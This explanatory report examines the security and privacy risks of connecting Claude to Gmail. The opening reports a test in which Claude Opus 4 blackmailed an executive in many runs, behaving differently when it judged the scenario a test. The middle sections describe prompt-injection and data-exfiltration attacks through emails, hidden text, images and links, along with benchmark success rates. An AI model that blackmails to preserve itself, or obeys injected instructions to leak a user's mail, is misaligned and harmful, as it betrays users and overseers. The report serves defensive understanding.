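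Anthropic sorted Claude Opus 4's runs by what the model had written about its situation. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it had concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it had concluded that it was a test. This counts against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious test, because a model doing that should have blackmailed him more often when it thought it was being tested. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behavior.

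Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had stopped using blackmail in this test, compared with an earlier rate of 96%. This is weaker evidence about new situations, because the experiment is now famous and later models' training data probably includes descriptions of it. A model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in a real mailbox.

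## Hidden instructions in emails and documents

An outsider can also get Claude to misuse a mailbox through prompt injection. The attacker places text in material that a model will read, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. Email suits this attack because anyone who knows a user's address can put text in their inbox.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report it published with that model in September, gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with a hidden request to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks Claude to summarize the inbox, Claude reads the hidden request along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

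### Why a model can obey a stranger

An ordinary mail program keeps commands separate from content. Priya gives commands by clicking buttons, and the program displays the body of an email without acting on it. With a language model such as Claude, Priya's request, Anthropic's standing instructions and the text of every email Claude opens enter the context window as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark the source of each part and train the model to give the user's words more authority than a stranger's. But the model learns this distinction from examples, and the way it processes text doesn't guarantee that it will always apply the distinction.

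Ignoring every request in an email wouldn't work either. One of Priya's colleagues emailed her asking her to send a supplier the revised contract by Wednesday. Claude should add this to her task list but not send the contract. If Priya then tells Claude to go ahead, it should send it. The right action depends on what Priya wants, so a filter that examines only the email can't determine it.

The attacker can also hide the text from Priya by making it white on a white background. She can't see it when she reads the email in Gmail, but Claude can still read it because it receives the email as plain text, without the colors.

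Strangers can also send calendar invitations, share documents and publish web pages that Claude may open during a search. Now that Claude can read email attachments, attackers can put instructions in those too.

### The three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities of an agent that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to content the attacker can influence, and a way to send information out. Claude's connectors had two of these capabilities at launch and now have all three.

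| Condition | April 2025 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Email, calendar and documents | The same |
| Untrusted content | Incoming mail, invitations and shared documents | The same, and later attachments |
| A way to send data out | None in the connectors themselves | Sending, replying, forwarding and sharing files |

However, Claude has features beyond the connectors. One of them, Research, could use both a user's mailbox and the web from the start, and web access can send data out. When a program opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site, and that address can contain other information that the site's owner can record.

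Anthropic restricts which addresses Claude can open. In September 2025, Willison tested the Claude app and found that it could not open an address Claude had composed itself, which blocks the simplest kind of leak. But in July 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap. Claude could follow links on pages it had already opened, so a hostile site could collect information about the user from the links Claude chose. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by stopping Claude from following such links.

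Paul's attack drew on what Claude remembered from earlier chats, not on Gmail, but a similar attack might have worked on an email in the same conversation. Willison's 2025 test came five months after the Workspace integration launched, so it doesn't show whether the same restriction applied in April. The read-only connectors may have been safer than today's, but they weren't necessarily safe when web access was on.

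The calendar may also have been a way to leak private information before August 2026. Claude could create events by March of that year. If it could already invite outside guests, it could have sent them private information in the invitation's title or description.

In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) warns that an attacker could also use an email agent to intercept password resets and take over the victim's other accounts.

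Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker with no way to get data out could still try to have Claude trash a file, decline a meeting or give Priya a false answer. For instance, even with a read-only connector, a planted email might lead Claude to give her the attacker's account number when she asks for her supplier's bank details.

### ShadowLeak and Superhuman

Researchers have found serious leaks in products that resemble Claude's integration. One flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail and let it browse the web. When the agent read an attacker's email, hidden instructions in the message could lead it to send information from the mailbox to the attacker. The victim did not have to click anything or even open the email, according to *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory from Radware, the security firm that discovered the flaw.

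The data left from OpenAI's servers, not from the victim's computer, so a company's own network defenses would have had little chance of noticing. Radware lists personal and medical information, business deals, legal strategy and login credentials as examples of what an attacker could have reached, not as a record of actual thefts. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team.

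ShadowLeak is relevant to judging Claude's April 2025 release because the agent it targeted could also read a mailbox and connect to the web. The attack did not require the agent to send any email.

The second case involved Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how a user asked only for a summary of recent mail, and the assistant submitted the user's sensitive emails to an online form that the attacker could read. Willison (2026), in a note of the same title, wrote that the assistant submitted dozens of emails, some with financial, legal or medical information.

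Superhuman's program allowed images to load from a Google site that could also record data included in the request, so the leak happened when the program displayed the assistant's answer. A confirmation prompt before sending email would not have prevented it, because the assistant never sent an email. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

Other companies then had similar problems. In April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI about a leak in its Codex agent, which also used an image and a Google form. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* reports that a request to sort through email was enough to expose legal correspondence, financial plans and security notices. OpenAI has also fixed that flaw.

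Anthropic's Cowork could also leak files, though this did not involve the Gmail connector. Cowork limits which sites it can contact, but in January 2026 Willison described PromptArmor's finding that an attacker could still receive a user's files through Anthropic's own service, which was on its list of approved sites.

Security researchers found all of these flaws by testing the products. In February 2026, Fowler had not heard of any major security disaster caused by an email agent, but he warned that attackers might not have started trying seriously yet.

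### The connectors and the browser extension

Claude's Chrome extension can also read Gmail, but it operates the website in the user's browser instead of using the Gmail connector. A flaw in one may not affect people who use only the other.

An attacker could also reach more through the browser extension than through the Gmail connector. The connector is limited to its published tools and the Google permissions the user granted. The extension works in a browser where the user may be signed in to a bank, a shop and a company's internal systems. Disconnecting Gmail in Claude's settings doesn't prevent the extension from opening Gmail in the browser.

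Anthropic separately tests how well Claude resists hidden instructions in the browser. For its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, it placed attacks in 129 simulated environments and made ten attempts in each. It ran the models in Cowork, first without safeguards and then in Auto mode, which screens incoming content and checks outgoing actions.

| Model, with extended reasoning on | Successful attempts without safeguards | In Auto mode |
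|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic about the zero. It is a strong result, but in September Anthropic said it had developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them on newer ones. An attacker who could practice against the latest model in Auto mode might find an attack that works. The Decoder also noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

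### How often attacks succeed

AgentDojo, from 2024, is the best-known early test of agents that handle office data. It hides instructions in simulated emails, calendars and files, among other places, and measures whether the model carries out the attacker's task. Tests from that period are now of little use for comparing models. By July 2026, Claude models had reached the top of the scale on most public benchmarks for prompt injection, according to Anthropic.

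Human attackers provide a harder test. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to take control of an agent without the user noticing. Every model failed some of the time. The competition was not fully independent of the companies it tested. Employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic helped write the paper on it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), as did staff from British and American government institutes.

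Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks that had worked against several models in its competitions. The September 2026 version has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to steal data, destroy it, take over a system or move money. The table gives the chance that an attacker finds at least one working attack within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
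|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but 3.77% of those hidden in other content, which suggests why access to a mailbox matters so much.

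The benchmark's tool-use scenarios most resemble Claude's work with the Google connectors, and no attack on Fable 5.1 in those scenarios succeeded within 15 attempts. Most of its failures came when it operated a computer through the screen. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, so the finished product should do better.

These results do not establish that the connectors are safe, because the scenarios did not test the actual Gmail connector and the attackers had developed their attacks against other models. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Opus 5's score also changed with the test. Its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks.

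Attacks that adapt can succeed far more often than those in the fixed benchmark. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, learns from earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained it on 40 programming scenarios using older Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. In the fixed benchmark's programming scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success.

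Much of this failure came from a filter meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking, which sent 95% of the requests to Opus 4.8, an older and less resistant model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of the attacks on those succeeded. The filter diverts fewer than 10% of requests in the benchmark's tool-use scenarios, so this problem should affect email work less. Anthropic considers the Shade test more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk discovery with each attempt.

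Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test in the report, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant overall. The Fable 5.1 results are also one version old, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on November 9.

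### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Willison writes that in application security, "99% is a failing grade." A defense that works 99% of the time may only delay an attacker who can keep sending email.

Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist similar ones. The formula therefore overstates what persistence achieves against one target. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from 2025. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, from which the formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%, so 100 attempts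 still gave the attacker a better-than-even chance.

Even if an attack is unlikely to work on any particular user, an attacker can send the same email to many people. If 100,000 people had Claude read it and the attack worked 0.1% of the time, the attacker could expect about 100 victims.

These rates apply only when Claude reads the hostile text. Claude may never open the attacker's message if Priya asks about one thread with her supplier, but it probably will if she asks for a summary of everything that arrived overnight.

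### What the defenses leave open

Anthropic trains its models to recognize and ignore injected instructions. Training has clearly helped, since attacks in the browser test worked about an eighth as often on Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8. But more powerful models are not always more resistant. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 failed in that test about 30 times as often as the smaller Sonnet 5.

In many of its products, Anthropic also uses software that inspects the result of each tool call before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. With this screening on, the success rate of Shade's attempts against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26% to 2.05%, but Shade still broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. Screening office mail may be harder than screening code, because office mail often contains legitimate instructions.

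Auto mode adds a check on what the model is about to do. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both the screening and this check. The check adds protection to the extent that it catches attacks the screening misses, and the browser results suggest that it often does. But tools set to "Always allow" usually skip the check, so a hostile email has one less defense to get past.

Restricting the tools is more dependable, because a blocked tool stays blocked no matter how convincing the attacker's text is. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent this kind of theft is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the easiest to remove is usually the ability to send data out. Priya could block the tools for sending mail and sharing files, then send Claude's drafts herself.

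Fowler describes a stricter arrangement, used by someone he spoke to, in which the agent can read email but can't change anything in the mailbox or connect to the internet. It writes its suggested replies to a plain text file, where nobody can hide instructions in the formatting, and a person reviews them. This agent can do much less. For example, it couldn't answer Priya's question about competing suppliers, because that requires both her email and the web.

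A developer can also overlook a way for data to leak. The overlooked route was an image in Superhuman and an approved site in Cowork. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without asking. Although such a message went to the person who already owned the data, opening it could load images from an outside site and leak information to that site.

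Approval is the defense users control most directly. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* calls it the best protection and advises readers to have Claude ask before sending email. Users in Auto mode have to change a setting to do this. Users can still miss a dangerous request, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did, and approving outgoing mail doesn't protect them from a false answer in the chat.

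Google advises people who use its Workspace servers to connect only AI applications they trust, avoid having the applications process emails and documents from unverified sources, and review everything the applications do. It warns that hidden instructions could otherwise let an attacker change, steal or delete users' data.

The advice about unverified sources is hard to follow with email because people want an assistant partly to deal with mail from strangers. The hotel that asked Priya for a price was a stranger when it first wrote. When Priya only needs her own team's tasks, she could limit Claude's searches to her colleagues' addresses and keep web search off. This would keep out most hostile mail, but not a message from a colleague whose account an attacker had taken over.

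## What happens to the user's data

Even if no attacker reaches Priya's mailbox, Claude's work there leaves copies of some of her email with Anthropic. Suppose Marta, who buys supplies for the hotel, writes, "Daniel is on sick leave until March, so please send the invoice to me." When Priya asks what the hotel wants, Claude answers that the invoice should go to Marta because Daniel is on sick leave until March.

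### From Gmail to Anthropic's servers

When the connector fetches an email, the original stays in Gmail. Anthropic keeps a copy with the chat on its own servers and encrypts it in storage and in transit. The user can delete the copy by deleting the chat.

Deleting an email in Gmail probably doesn't delete the copy in a Claude chat, because Anthropic ties the copy to the chat rather than the mailbox. Disconnecting Gmail probably doesn't delete it either. As of April 2026, Anthropic promised in its *User terms* for connectors to delete the access tokens when a user disconnects, but not email already in a chat.

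Anthropic also logs the inputs and results of tool calls. Here the inputs would include Claude's search terms, and the results would include Marta's email. Anthropic gives no separate retention period for these logs. They may be the copy that is deleted with the chat, but Anthropic doesn't confirm this.

### How long Anthropic keeps it

Anthropic lists its retention periods for individual accounts in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The periods are mostly the same for both.

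| What Anthropic holds | Free, Pro and Max | Team and Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| A saved chat | No fixed limit | Until someone deletes it or the organization's own limit applies |
| A deleted chat | Up to 30 more days | Up to 30 more days |
| Chats the user allows for training | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity | Does not apply |
| A chat flagged for breaking Anthropic's usage rules | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
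| The safety scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Feedback | 5 years | 5 years |

If Priya deletes the chat on December 7, it disappears from her history immediately and should be gone from Anthropic's systems by January 6. If she never deletes it, Marta's email could stay there for years. Anthropic may also keep chats longer if the law requires it or to settle a dispute.

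If Claude gets the summary wrong and Priya clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the related conversation for up to five years. It leaves out the raw email but keeps Claude's answer, including the part about Daniel's sick leave.

Claude doesn't save incognito chats to the user's history, but an organization's owners can still obtain them through a data export. Anthropic also gives conflicting accounts of how long it keeps these chats for businesses. According to its retention policy, it deletes them within 30 days, but according to its guide to memory, it keeps them for at least 30 days.

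Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or answers. These agreements cover developers who build on Anthropic's models and some uses of Claude Code, but not ordinary chat on the Enterprise plan. A company therefore can't use one to keep its employees' Claude chats involving Gmail off Anthropic's servers.

Since June 9, 2026, even customers with zero retention have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This system may have relaxed the June rule for some customers.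 Neither change affects how long Anthropic keeps Priya's chats.

### When email can end up in training data

When the Workspace integration launched in April 2025, Anthropic did not collect ordinary consumer chats to train its models. In August, it announced that it would start, and gave users a choice. Anthropic describes this as an explicit opt-in, but BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* gave instructions for opting out. People with individual accounts may want to check the setting rather than assume it is off.

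Anthropic does not train on Team or Enterprise data. For individual accounts, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that training data excludes "raw content from connectors" even if the user allows training. The rest of the conversation is eligible for training, including anything the user copies into it. Anthropic's help page on the Google connectors adds that Claude's answers may be used too, even when they contain specific information from the user's email.

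Suppose Priya has a Pro account and has allowed training. The rule divides her chat about the invoice like this:

| Text in the chat | Can Anthropic train on it? |
|---|---|
| Marta's email, as the connector returned it | No |
| Priya's question | Yes |
| Claude's answer about Marta and Daniel | Yes |
| A sentence from the email that Priya pastes in | Yes |

The exclusion covers Marta's email but not the facts Claude repeats from it. If Priya asked Claude to show her the whole message, the answer could contain every word. Anthropic's assurance on the same help page that private information "remains private" is therefore too broad. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers a reply that Claude writes and sends through the connector, since that text goes to Gmail instead of coming from it.

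Before training on chats, Anthropic separates them from the user's ID and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Separating the ID hides the user's identity but not the names of other people mentioned in the chat, so their privacy depends on the software.

If Priya turns the setting off, Anthropic won't use her old or new chats in later training. Deleting a chat also keeps it out of later training. Neither step removes her data from a model that Anthropic has already trained or is training now.

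Even when a user turns off the model training setting, Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag to train models that detect misuse. It may also train on conversations that users submit as feedback. Incognito chats are excluded from the training that the setting controls, even when the setting is on.

### What Google allows

Google's rules for companies whose software handles Workspace data cover MCP connections as well as older kinds of app. The approved uses of Gmail data include tools that make email more productive, such as AI summaries, so summarizing Marta's message is clearly allowed. Google prohibits companies from selling her data or using it to target ads or judge someone's creditworthiness.

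Google also bans people at these companies from reading users' data, with four exceptions:

- The user has explicitly agreed to let them see specific messages or files.
- The company has combined and anonymized the data for internal operations.
- They need to read it for security, such as to investigate abuse.
- The law requires it.

An Anthropic employee couldn't open Marta's email just to see how well Claude had summarized it, unless Priya agreed.

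Google's limit on training is stricter than Anthropic's. Google forbids companies to use a user's Workspace data to train or improve an AI model, except one personalized for that user. *Application Use Cases*, Google's guidance for developers under review, extends the ban to data "aggregated, anonymized, or derived" from what the app obtained.

Claude's answer about Daniel looks like derived data, because Claude based it on an email it got through the Gmail connector. Yet Anthropic reserves the right to train on such answers if the user allows it. Google's rule on training has no exception for user consent, though its rule on human reading does. The same reasoning doesn't extend to text that Priya copies from Gmail by hand, because the app never obtained it from Google.

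On a plain reading, Anthropic's exception for Claude's answers conflicts with Google's policy. Anthropic might remove these answers before training, despite reserving the right to use them, or Google might regard them as part of the user's chat. Either could explain the conflict, but neither company addresses it in its policies.

Google can cut off an app that breaks the rules. It also requires security assessments of apps that can read email, and may demand a periodic review by an outside assessor. It is harder for outsiders to check whether a developer trains models on user data. When Google asks about this during a review, the developer confirms by email that it complies and publishes a statement saying so.

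### What Claude remembers

Claude's memory can carry information from one conversation into the next. Since August 25, 2026, Claude has saved individual topics during a chat instead of summarizing the conversation afterward, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Claude shares these topics with Cowork when Cowork runs in the cloud.

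According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, these topics can include the people in a user's work and life. Claude might save the fact that Marta handles the hotel's invoices and use it when Priya bills the hotel again. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude may save something it learned only from a connector. Its example is a deadline that the user mentions. By contrast, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps, including Gmail, as a possible source of memories.

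It is safest to assume that Claude can remember facts from email, because its answers about that email are part of the chat. When a user deletes a chat, Claude keeps the memories that came from it. Priya could delete the invoice chat, wait 30 days and still find a note about Marta in Claude's memory settings. She would have to delete the note separately. Some Enterprise customers still have the older memory system, which updates its summary when someone deletes a chat.

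By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. But Anthropic describes these as topics about the user, so Daniel's sick leave may not count. Claude never saves some other details, including financial account numbers and government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

Memory is on by default for individual accounts and off for Team and Enterprise. If an organization turns it on, its owners can't view or edit a member's memories inside Claude, but the organization's data exports include them, so they aren't private from the employer.

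On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats, and this setting is on by default. As long as Priya keeps the invoice chat, Claude may find its summary of Marta's email when she asks a later question.

### People who never agreed

Only Priya agreed to connect her mailbox. Daniel may not even know that Marta mentioned him. The controls described so far belong to Priya or her employer, so Marta can't see the chat, delete it or choose whether Anthropic trains on Claude's answer.

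Anthropic acknowledges in a privacy notice that its services may process personal data about people who have no account, and that these people may have privacy rights. But to use those rights, they would first have to find out that Claude had read about them.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an employer duties toward people like Marta and Daniel. When Priya's company turns on the connector for work email, the company is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. Anthropic is normally the "processor", which handles the data for the company under a contract, and it offers a data processing addendum for this purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its guidelines on controllers and processors that a company's weak bargaining power does not justify accepting unlawful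 terms from a large provider.

The company also needs a legal basis for having Claude read the mail. Asking employees for consent is a poor choice, because the Board's 2020 guidelines on consent warn that employees often can't refuse their employer freely. Asking everyone who writes to the company would be impractical. A more likely basis is the company's legitimate interest in handling its mail efficiently, which it must weigh against the interests of the people whose information is in that mail.

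The GDPR gives health information, such as Daniel's sick leave, extra protection. A legitimate interest alone is not enough to process it, so the company would need a further ground that the law recognizes. The company can't stop clients from mentioning an illness, but it can avoid connecting mailboxes where health information is common, such as the human resources department's.

The company must also tell people how it uses their data, usually in a privacy notice, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. In 2017, European regulators published nine criteria for high risk and advised that meeting two is usually enough to require a formal assessment. The criteria include new technology, sensitive data and data about vulnerable people, such as employees. A connector that reads staff email could easily meet two of these. The guidance predates Claude's connectors, so each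 company has to apply it to its own case.

If Daniel asks Priya's company for the data it holds about him, the company may have to search employees' Claude chats as well as their mailboxes, and exports from Claude would help with that search. The GDPR does not apply to someone who uses Claude on a personal mailbox for purely private purposes, so Marta and Daniel would have fewer rights against a friend than against a business.

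### The Cathedral intrusion

All these policies depend on Anthropic keeping outsiders away from the data. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal business systems.

Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's systems through other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales, human resources and office technology. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic program that lets outside researchers look for security flaws.

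The 12-hour headline figure covers only the part that worked. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reported that, by Anthropic's account, Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic user account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic said Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to Claude, Claude's answers, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

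If so, Priya's retrieved email was probably safe too, since Anthropic stores it with her chats. The statement comes from the company with the most to lose, but Cathedral's reported findings support it. Cathedral wanted to show how serious the intrusion was, so it would have had good reason to mention customer conversations if it had reached them. The news reports don't mention the tokens that give Claude access to users' Google accounts. Anthropic keeps those tokens in a separate encrypted store, and their theft could expose far more than one chat.

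Cathedral called the intrusion a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary office software had exposed one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the testing program's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have a commercial interest in their version of events, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data.

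Anthropic's response limited the damage. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and a spokesperson said "we shut off their access the same day" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws, and it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it.

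Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request. He concluded that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although he considered this hard for every company. Priya's employer has the same problem when it connects Claude to Gmail, because Claude becomes an outside program with access to its systems.
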